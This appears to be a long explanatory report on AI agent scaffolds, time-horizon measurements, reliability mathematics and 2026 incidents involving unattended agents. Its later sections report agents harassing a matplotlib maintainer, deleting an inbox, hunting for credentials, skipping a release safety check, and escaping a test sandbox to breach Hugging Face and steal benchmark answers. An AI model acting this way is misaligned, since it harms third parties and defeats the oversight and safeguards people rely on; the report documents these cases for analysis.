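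How a model is trained seems to affect how well it works in an unfamiliar scaffold. In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026), a model trained on recorded runs produced a valid submission only 17.7% of the time in a scaffold that was new to it. A version that had practised in synthetic environments did so 83.9% of the time in the same scaffold. A model that copies recorded runs may learn the habits of one scaffold, and less about the work itself than it would through practice.

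The leading commercial models depend on their own scaffolds much less than these small ones do, at least for coding. Neither Claude Code nor Codex had a clear lead in METR's test. In Liu and Han's test, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the hardest 45 problems in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. Claude Code led by about two points on the larger set, but the lead wasn't significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. GPT-5.4 did poorly in CORE-Agent but fairly well in OpenCode, so its poor results are more likely due to CORE-Agent's faults than to dependence on Codex.

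Outsiders can sometimes rebuild a scaffold that a developer keeps private. OpenAI published scores for its open-weight model gpt-oss-20b without disclosing the tools or scaffold behind them. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) reports that the model still called particular tools when the prompt listed none, and infers from those calls which tools it was trained with. With those tools and its original message format, the model scored 60.4% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with OpenAI's published 60.7%.

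### Useful but not scarce

A good scaffold can therefore make a large difference, and good scaffolds are widely available. Codex, OpenCode, OpenHands, Goose and mini-SWE-agent are all open source. Claude Code is proprietary, but Liu and Han ran models from several other companies in it, and Gundlach and colleagues note that its code leaked in March 2026.

The model companies' private improvements to scaffolds seem modest. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, puts the companies' advantage over the best open-source results at 2 to 4 points for Claude and Gemini models of the same generation. It attributes the gap to details such as prompt design, choosing between several candidate answers and using more computing power at run time. It concludes that a scaffold's complexity poorly predicts how well it works.

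Finding the right scaffold for each model isn't a serious obstacle either. In *Harness-Bench*, Yao and colleagues used some of the tasks to choose the best scaffold for each model and then tested those choices on the rest. Compared with using one good scaffold for every model, this raised the share of fully completed tasks by less than three points and hardly changed the average score.

Models can also write scaffolds. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), researchers had AI systems build scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini. Without a scaffold, the model averaged 49% on a set of reasoning tests. All 11 set-ups improved on this, by an average of 27.5 points, though a scaffold based on human insights still did better on some of the tests. The model could also attempt the test questions in a single call, so the result may not carry over to jobs that take an agent hours.

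Davidson and colleagues expected in 2023 that such improvements would be hard to govern, because they are cheap to develop and many people could add them to an existing model. The abundance of public scaffolds supports that view. Gundlach and colleagues nevertheless think scaffolds will become more expensive to design and more closely fitted to particular models, and so will increase the large companies' advantage. That may happen, but in the comparisons so far, anyone with access to a strong model could usually get most of its coding ability with a publicly available scaffold.

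## Why long tasks fail

Many of the tests that compared scaffolds used tasks that would take a person less than an hour. A longer task gives an agent more chances to go wrong, and even a low error rate adds up. Suppose that each step succeeds with probability p, that the steps are independent, and that the agent never repairs a mistake. It then completes a task of n steps with this probability:

```
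P(success) = p^n
```

An agent with a 99% chance of completing each step finishes 90% of 10-step tasks, 37% of 100-step tasks and less than 1% of 500-step tasks. Raising the per-step success rate to 99.9% increases the share of 100-step tasks it finishes from 37% to 90%, so an improvement that is barely noticeable on short tests can make a large difference on long ones.

Real agents don't fit these assumptions very well. They can read an error message and try again, and some tasks are harder than others at every step.

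### An agent's half-life

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, put the same idea in terms of time. Ord, a researcher at Oxford, assumed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate then falls with the length of the task in the way that a radioactive substance decays:

```
P(success on a task of length t) = (1/2)^(t / T50)
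```

An agent's 50% time horizon, or T50, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. If an agent has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The horizon for any other success rate p is T50 multiplied by ln(p)/ln(0.5). That factor is 0.32 for 80%, 0.15 for 90% and about 0.014 for 99%. An agent that completes half of all 12-hour tasks would complete 80% of tasks lasting just under four hours and 99% of tasks lasting about ten minutes.

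Ord found that this curve fitted METR's first results, on 170 tasks, about as well as METR's own curve, even though it had one adjustable number instead of two. He took this as indirect evidence that a long task is a chain of parts that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

People did better on long tasks than the formula predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies a success rate of 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. They may have been better at correcting their mistakes, though Ord noted that combining people of different abilities in one curve could produce the same pattern.

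### What a time horizon measures

METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. It hires professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs an agent on each task, usually six times, and fits a curve to the agent's success rate at different task lengths:

```
P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / T50)^b)
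```

The number b sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the success rate on the curve equals 50% and 80%.

The calculation doesn't use the agent's running time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR's typical long task resembles debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems would count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not one long task.

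The 50% horizon has grown from minutes to many hours:

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
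| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

All rows except the last come from estimates METR published in January 2026. They are approximate, because METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting on 3 March. The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), written two days after the correction. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March already thought this much too conservative.

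The intervals are widest for the strongest models because METR had few tasks hard enough to test them. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and it had timed people on just five of those. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

By June, METR (2026) couldn't establish an upper limit on Claude Mythos 5's abilities, even with 38 of its hardest software tasks. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. The model occasionally misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue.

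*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November with much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. METR's original estimate, for models from 2019 to 2025, was seven months.

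The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times could plausibly more than double or halve them.

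Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor doesn't always represent the same amount of progress, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for them. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Part of the increase from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet falls within that easier range.

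### The missing 80%

Ord's formula predicts that a model's 80% horizon will be 0.32 times its 50% horizon, but measured 80% horizons have been shorter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. When GPT-5 came out, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that its horizons on METR's original task set were 25 minutes and 2 hours 17 minutes. The ratio between them is 0.18.

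Ord later changed his mind. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had added one number, k, to the formula:

```
P(success on a task of length t) = (1/2)^((t / T50)^k)
```

The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is less than 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6, compared with about 0.37 for people. Newer models had lower failure rates overall, but k had hardly changed.

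With k at 0.6, the formula gives an 80% horizon of 0.15 times the 50% horizon, which is closer to GPT-5's result. The table compares the two versions for an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours:

| Success rate | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 24 hours | 38 hours |
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 52 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 49 minutes | 31 minutes |
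| 99% | 10 minutes | 37 seconds |

A falling failure rate helps with very long tasks but hurts anyone who needs an agent to be right nearly every time. The bottom row is mostly guesswork, though. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, and Ord says its 99% horizon is about 20 times as long. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

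### Failures cluster by task

METR's curve uses only whether each run succeeded, not when it went wrong, so it can't show why the failure rate falls. An agent that gets through the early part of a task may have understood it and so rarely fail later, but the same pattern would appear if some tasks were harder than others.

An agent might face hard tasks, on which its half-life is one hour, and equally common easy tasks, on which its half-life is 20 hours. It would fail 27% of one-hour tasks, and nearly all those failures would be on hard tasks. At eight hours it would almost never complete a hard task, so nearly all its successes would be on easy ones, and a ninth hour would lower its overall success rate only from 38% to 37%. The average failure rate per hour would be much lower by then, although neither kind of task gets safer as it goes on. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to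 the original paper.

METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that such differences are large. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had been a coin toss, all six runs would have had the same result on only about 3% of tasks.

Results on an older benchmark show a similar pattern. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) reports that GPT-4o passed 61% of single attempts at a set of retail tasks and passed the same task eight times in a row 25% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, it would have passed eight in a row 2% of the time.

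Because failures cluster in certain jobs, an agent given the same job every night may be far more dependable than its average score suggests, if the job is one it can do consistently. A few supervised runs will usually expose a job it can't do at all, but they can't establish high reliability. It would take about 300 consecutive successful runs to be 95% confident that an agent fails less than 1% of the time.

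### What happens as tasks get longer

Khanal and colleagues studied reliability more directly by running ten open-weight models three times on each of 396 tasks with each of two scaffolds, for a total of 23,392 completed runs. They divided the tasks equally among software engineering, web research and document processing, and among four lengths, from under five minutes of human work to over two hours.

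In a plain ReAct loop, the average success rate fell from 76% on the shortest tasks to 52% on the longest. The order of the models changed as well:

| Model | Under 5 minutes | 5 to 30 minutes | 30 minutes to 2 hours | Over 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 89.9% | 78.8% | 66.7% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 93.9% | 81.8% | 82.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 84.8% | 79.8% |
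| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 47.5% | 22.2% | 34.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 44.4% | 37.4% | 54.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 73.7% | 52.5% | 62.6% | 55.6% |

GLM-4.5 Air came first on the shortest tasks and fourth on the longest. Its first place meant little because four models were within two points of each other, but its 28-point fall was well outside the margin of error. Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B were almost level on the shortest tasks and 20 points apart on the longest, a gap that testing them only on five-minute tasks could not have predicted.

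The type of work mattered more than its length. On a scale that gives partial credit, scores for software tasks fell from 0.90 to 0.44 as the tasks got longer, while scores for document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for a software task of the same length. This fits the simple formula, which depends on the number of steps, better than a constant chance of failure per human minute.

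On tasks of 30 minutes to 2 hours, eight of the ten models tested by Khanal and colleagues succeeded more often than independent errors would predict. The prediction treats such a task as four short ones, so it is the model's short-task success rate to the fourth power. Khanal and colleagues also concluded that reliability falls faster than it would if errors were independent, because an agent that has made one mistake tends to persist in it, but their figures don't support this as a general rule. Their two examples of a faster fall, Qwen3 30B and the small Mistral Nemo, are weaker models, and Mistral Nemo fell faster only at the second-shortest task length.

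GLM-4.5 Air failed to complete the first part of the task in 1% of the shortest tasks and 25% of the longest. If long tasks failed only because errors accumulated, the first part should have been about equally easy at every length. Either the long tasks were harder from the start, or their first parts were longer.

An agent's own mistakes can still mislead it, because the scaffold returns them to the model at every later step. BabyAGI's invented weather forecast is an extreme case. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, describes more ordinary cases, in which agents lose track of an earlier decision, drift from the goal or declare a half-finished job done. A more capable model may make fewer such mistakes, but the formula's assumption that each step is independent fails whenever a mistake affects later steps.

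### Notes don't guarantee reliability

Saving notes didn't improve any model's score on tasks longer than 30 minutes in Khanal and colleagues' study, though notes seem like they should help an agent that forgets its earlier decisions. The study's second scaffold let the agent save notes and added them to the model's instructions at every step. The paper lists six of the ten models as worse off and four as unaffected.

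Two of the six models lost only 0.03 on the partial-credit scale, as did one of the models listed as unaffected, so the harm is clear in fewer than the six reported. Kimi K2.5 and Mistral Small 3.2 lost the most, at 0.14 and 0.13. Writing notes takes steps and rereading them takes tokens, and the test limited both.

The result is evidence against only one simple kind of memory. The plain loop already kept the conversation history, so many of the notes probably repeated what the model could see. But in Lewis's test with a very small context window, shortening old results and responding when the agent got stuck helped a lot.

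Chen and colleagues separate three properties that people often confuse: how many steps a task needs, how much text a model can take in at once, and whether a system keeps information for later. A model with a huge context window, for example, can still start every session with no information from the last one.

### Splitting, checking and restarting

Khanal and colleagues recommend dividing a long task into short ones and restarting the agent at the start of each. They estimate that this could raise DeepSeek V3's success rate on the longest tasks from about 80% to 93%, its rate on short tasks. But 93% is the chance of completing one short part, and the whole task succeeds only if every part does. With four parts, the chance is about 75%, lower than the 80% for doing the long task in one go.

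Splitting helps when something checks each part, because the scaffold can then discard a failure before later work depends on it. The table gives the chance of a correct result for a task with ten parts, if the agent has a 90% chance of getting each part right and every attempt is independent:

| Method | Whole task correct |
|---|---|
| One attempt, no checks | 35% |
| Up to three attempts at the whole task, perfect check at the end | 72% |
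| Up to three attempts at each part, perfect check after each | 99% |
| Repeat each part until it passes a check that misses 20% of bad work | 80% |
| Repeat each part until it passes a check that misses 50% of bad work | 58% |

Checking each part also adds little work in this example, since the agent needs only 1.1 attempts per part on average. Restarting the whole task discards the good parts along with the bad one.

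In the last two rows, more attempts can't raise the success rate above a ceiling, because the agent stops when a result passes the check, even if the result is bad. The problem is worse on hard parts. If an agent gets a part right only 10% of the time and the check misses 20% of bad work, about 64% of the results that pass will be wrong. An unattended agent that keeps trying until it passes a weak test is likely to pass without doing the job.

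Retries also help less when failures cluster on the same tasks. Suppose an agent always solves a third of its tasks, never solves another third and has an even chance on the rest, which is roughly how GPT-5 performs near its horizon. One attempt succeeds half the time, and three attempts with a perfect check raise this to 62.5%. The figure would be 87.5% if every attempt at every task were an independent coin toss. To solve the tasks it always fails, the agent needs a different approach, a better tool or a better model.

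In programming, the usual checks are the compiler, which rejects code that breaks the rules of the language, and automated tests, which run the program and compare its output with the right answer. A programmer can have the scaffold save each version that passes and return to it after a failure. But these checks can miss errors, and Chen and colleagues cite research that attributes some reported successes on SWE-bench to weak tests.

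Asking a model to review its own work is a poor substitute for outside feedback. According to Chen and colleagues, self-correction doesn't reliably improve reasoning unless the model gets information from outside, such as the output of a program it has run. AutoGPT's self-criticism field provided no such information, and a model that misunderstood a task the first time may well misunderstand it again when reviewing its answer.

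Restarting an agent is useful when its history has become misleading. The fresh agent doesn't see the failed attempts and could repeat them, so it needs a short, accurate record of what was finished and what failed. Khanal and colleagues suggest restarting an agent from its last checked result when its tool use becomes erratic, but they didn't test this.

Their warning sign needs more work too. It measures the variety of tools in the last five calls, and using four different tools would cross its low threshold. A capable agent might do that while searching, reading, editing and testing a file, but an agent stuck repeating one command would not trigger the warning.

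Some long tasks are hard to split at all. METR chooses tasks that people can't easily divide into independent pieces, so splitting helps least with the work that counts towards a long time horizon. Chen and colleagues say that the scaffold often limits the length of task an agent can complete, but METR found no clear advantage for Claude Code or Codex over its own scaffolds.

### Reliability in late 2026

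Unreliability is much less of a barrier than it was a year ago on work that software can check. Agents succeed on some tasks that take a person a week, and a 50% success rate can be good enough when failures do little harm and are easy to detect. A person can start several attempts in the evening and keep one that passes the checks.

Results from ordinary work are weaker. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how much coding agents helped the company's researchers. The agents completed 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

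Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

The gap is wider at higher success rates. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with an estimate based on METR's results and a general index of AI capabilities. The estimate puts the best models' 80% horizon, the length of task they can complete 80% of the time, at 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes. Matching the estimate to the models the companies actually used reduces the ratios to 33 and 41.

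If OpenAI's agents succeed 46% of the time on tasks of about three hours, Ord's original formula would put their 80% horizon at around 50 minutes, and the version with a falling failure rate would put it at about 24 minutes. The 12-minute figure is below both. It may come from a different month and model than the 46% figure, but the gap suggests that real work includes many short tasks at which agents fail.

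Naam goes too far in concluding that METR's chart is badly misleading about real work, because the two sets of figures measure different things. METR's human times come from people new to a project, so a job that takes them hours might take an experienced OpenAI researcher a few minutes. Researchers may also give agents tasks that turn out to be impossible, an objection Naam addresses in an addendum.

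METR says its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and scored substantially lower when people judged the whole piece of work than when it was scored automatically.

The November update also tested judgment. METR had models design new evaluations of AI systems, but its staff didn't consider any of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a separate test of six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, in which none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

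Unreliability therefore remains a barrier where nobody can easily tell good work from bad, or where one mistake does lasting harm. An agent can retry a coding problem it got wrong, but it can't undo sending a wrong invoice by trying again. Such jobs can be short, so a longer 50% horizon doesn't by itself make an agent fit to do them unattended.

The barrier is likely to keep shrinking on checkable tasks. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow much as those at 50% and 80% have. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, agents would need another 6 to 10 months to reach 80% on tasks they now complete half the time, depending on which version of Ord's formula is right. Reaching 99% would take about two to three years. Reinforcement learning works best on checkable tasks, so there is less reason to expect the same pace on work that depends on judgment.

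## What unattended agents have done in practice

Long unattended runs have done best on problems where a computer could check the answer. In September 2026, about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in finite time. The agents proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

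### 88 hours of mathematics

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes agents that ran on an internal model, which was more capable than GPT-6 Astra and still in training. The agents could run code and read a saved copy of the internet, and OpenAI kept them isolated and monitored. The scaffold divided them into groups whose members could message each other. The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages in 88 hours, more than eight a second, so nobody could have read them all as they arrived.

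OpenAI's researchers still steered the run as a whole. They chose the problems and gave groups of agents different versions of each question, so that some groups tried to prove that singularities can't occur and others that they can. Nearly 100 agents then solved a similar problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. In response, the researchers moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and added the Euler result to their prompts.

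Later, the researchers used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The group that found the proof had received these ideas. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Because the check was so strict, one group's success was enough, no matter how many agents failed.

The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic dispute how independent the work was. They had announced AI-assisted results on closely related problems 12 hours before OpenAI announced its own. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that rumours of their method had reached OpenAI, whose researchers then completed the work with a single prompt.

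OpenAI confirms that a rumour about the pair prompted its effort, but says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was released. It can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* adds that both teams relied heavily on a strategy developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The proof is correct regardless of who deserves the credit, but a hint about which approach worked could have saved the agents much of the search.

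Few others could have paid for this run. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculated that the 300 billion output tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At the same rate, the 130 billion tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million.

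### 21 hours of searching DNA

Two weeks later, Anthropic announced that Claude agents had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system contains a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, next to a series of repeated DNA sequences. This layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says Claude found it "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

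Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) gives a more detailed account, based on Anthropic's technical report. The search took 949 agent sessions, 215.6 million tokens and 21.5 hours. Only the search ran without human intervention, and it ended with written reports for people to review. Anthropic's scientists then directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code, and people did all the laboratory work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the discovery as "mostly, though not entirely" Claude's.

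Here too, other researchers had been working on the same subject. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had studied these enzymes for four years without publishing their findings. The Irish Times reported in *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that they had also shared their research with Claude. Mestre worried that Anthropic had used it to train later models. Anthropic replied that it hadn't trained Claude on user transcripts and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. Bot Mutiny found no evidence that settles the question.

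The result's value is also harder to establish than a proof's. Anthropic doesn't know what the system does for the virus and hasn't shown that the enzyme is active. The agents finished in less than a day, but checking whether they found anything useful still requires slow laboratory work.

The search cost much less than the mathematics. If all 215.6 million tokens were output, they would cost about $8,600 at the current list price of Claude Fable 5.2. Input tokens could add to that if Anthropic's count left them out, but the total would probably still be in the thousands or tens of thousands of dollars.

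Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes another biology run, which used more hardware. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview were given 48 hours and up to 12,500 hours of Nvidia H100 GPU time to design binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, Anthropic also gave the models a long prompt and internet access, then left them to work. Claude chose where each binder should attach, ran existing open-source design programs and screened the candidates. At the $4.54 an hour that imec paid for a newer GPU, the full 12,500 hours would cost about $57,000. A university laboratory with a good grant could afford either of these biology runs, but not 10,000 agents for most of a week.

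### Trouble from ordinary runs

Much smaller runs have caused trouble. In February 2026, an agent using the name crabby-rathbun submitted a minor speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, one of its maintainers, rejected it. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had published about Shambaugh's "gatekeeping", adding, "Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib." It later posted an apology but kept submitting code to other projects and blogging about it (Willison, 2026).

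The agent appeared to run on OpenClaw, which works with many models. It needed only a GitHub account and a website to do this. The code, the reply and the blog post were all public, so the events are well documented, but the owner's role in them is not. Willison thought an OpenClaw agent might do this by itself, but pointed out that a person could easily have told it to. On 12 February, it wasn't clear whether the owner was paying attention.

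If the agent did act alone, it needed very little skill to do harm. It had to write an angry post, publish it and paste a link, none of which required it to code well. Two months earlier, agents in AI Village, a public experiment in which several agents work together, had wasted well-known programmers' time by sending them unrequested "acts of kindness". The OpenClaw agent that deleted Summer Yue's inbox also needed only a few simple actions after it lost the instruction to ask first.

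Anthropic records similar behaviour by its own employees' agents in an internal incident log. One agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster. Another tried to change the structure of a live database. After a login error, an agent searched settings files for other credentials instead of asking for permission. An agent told to "cancel my job" tried to delete the job with the most similar name, although it could have belonged to someone else. When a safety check stopped a software release, an agent tried again with an option that skipped the check.

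Anthropic calls most of this behaviour overeager, meaning that the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would allow. It treats honest mistakes separately, such as when an agent thinks a shared resource belongs only to a test. Better models should make fewer honest mistakes, but greater capability alone may not reduce overeagerness, because looking for ways around obstacles is also part of what makes an agent good at long tasks.

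The log is first-hand evidence, but Anthropic has published only selected examples from it, to explain why Claude Code needed auto mode. Some were attempts that may have done no damage. Employees had also refused some of the overreaching actions that Anthropic later used to test auto mode.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents broke into part of Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that they reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but that the company found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events. At the time, it assumed an outside attacker was responsible and didn't know which model the attacker had used.

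Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability. To measure the models' full ability, it had made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks and left out the filters that block risky activity in its public products.

The agents were supposed to be isolated, with no direct internet access and only a connection to an internal service that supplied software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to reach the internet. They then inferred that Hugging Face might have the benchmark's solutions, broke in and took them from its database. OpenAI says all the evidence suggests the models were "hyperfocused" on passing the test.

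People had told the agents to attack test systems and had removed some safeguards, but nobody had told them to attack another company. The breach also shows a limit of using isolation instead of approval prompts, because a sandbox with one useful connection to the outside can fail if the model is good enough at finding flaws in it.

This case is much better documented than the matplotlib one. The victim published its account before it knew who was responsible, and OpenAI has admitted fault and agrees with that account on the main points. Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July that details were still emerging. By then, OpenAI had brought in the security company CrowdStrike to help check what the agents had done, and METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour. OpenAI's review had also found that the agents used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services during the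 incident.

Other test environments also failed. A day before its disclosure, OpenAI had described pausing another unreleased model that escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their own agents had hacked companies after they were mistakenly given internet access during tests, according to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*. Anthropic paused training in late July and built a tool that automatically blocks apparent attempts to escape or exploit a test environment.

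### Attackers with cheap models

Some people deliberately use agents to do harm. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. The attackers use scaffolds that security professionals built to test their own defences, and run them with cheap, capable open-weight models or buy access to commercial models from illegal resellers. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports that organisations in several sectors have had incidents, and that one such scaffold was reportedly behind an October attack on the European Commission.

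According to the NCSC's post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, none of the weaknesses these agents exploit are new, and their tools give a typical attacker no new capability. The agents are faster than people, search more thoroughly, learn immediately from failed attempts and cost little to run in large numbers. They are also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though future versions might not be. The NCSC says ordinary good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen.

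This government agency summary does not include cases that outsiders can examine, and it does not give the model, success rate or amount of human steering for any one attack. Still, it suggests that a free scaffold and a downloadable model are already good enough for some criminals.

Defenders use the same combination. Hugging Face first tried to analyse its breach with commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked requests containing real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days.

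### Incidents without a total

These cases can't show how often unattended agents cause harm, because people rarely report an agent that checks an inbox and finds nothing, as they would one that attacks a programmer. Browser Use alone counted 1.6 million agent runs on its paid service in a month, so even thousands of public incidents could come from a small fraction of all runs. Anthropic's figures don't give a rate either, because the company collected examples of overreaching actions separately from its sample of ordinary ones.

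Some harm also goes unnoticed or unreported. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI is spending more than $500,000 a day to review 50 petabytes of records for unintended activity by its agents. The company has told the government of New South Wales that its agents accessed a state website, the sixth Australian government site for which it has given such notice. A user who runs one agent and keeps no such records might never find out what the agent did.

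Reports of successes are just as selective. OpenAI's agents worked on all the open Millennium Prize Problems and some others, and about 170 billion of their 300 billion output tokens went to problems other than Navier–Stokes. Apart from the Euler result, OpenAI's announcement lists no solutions from that work. Companies publish few figures of this kind, and even fewer about runs that failed completely.

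### Harm in a few steps

A known incident shows that something can happen, even if it rarely does. These cases suggest that agents too unreliable to finish long tasks can still do harm when left alone. An agent with a 99% chance of completing each step almost never finishes a 500-step task, but it finishes a three-step task about 97% of the time, and three steps are enough to publish an insult or delete a folder.

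Unreliability is more likely to cause accidents than to prevent them, because an agent that fails at its task keeps acting until something stops it. On SWE-bench, failed runs took longer than successful ones. If each step had a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing lasting damage, and the steps were independent, a 500-step run would have a 39% chance of doing some damage, whether or not it finished the job. The real rate is unknown and surely depends on what the agent can access.

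A low success rate offers only limited protection against deliberate attacks. An attacker's agent can usually detect whether it has got into a system, so it can fail often and move on to other targets. If each attempt on a different target had an independent 1% chance of success, there would be a 95% chance that at least one of 300 attempts succeeded. Cheap models make that many attempts affordable.

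One argument for still seeing unreliability as a safeguard is that the gravest harms require long, reliable action. An attack on a well-defended target may take thousands of steps, and one mistake can alert the defenders and end it. The evidence partly supports this argument. The Hugging Face breach involved thousands of actions and a model more capable than any OpenAI had released. By contrast, the attacks in the NCSC's November report, many of which used cheap open models, exploited familiar weaknesses and were easy to detect.

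That protection weakens as models improve. OpenAI cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which GPT-5.6 Sol and similar models were increasingly able to sustain complex attacks over many steps. In December, a week after its report on familiar weaknesses, the NCSC published another post, titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. Unreliability may still prevent the worst attacks for a while, but it did not protect Shambaugh or Yue's inbox.

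## Proposals to restrict autonomous agents

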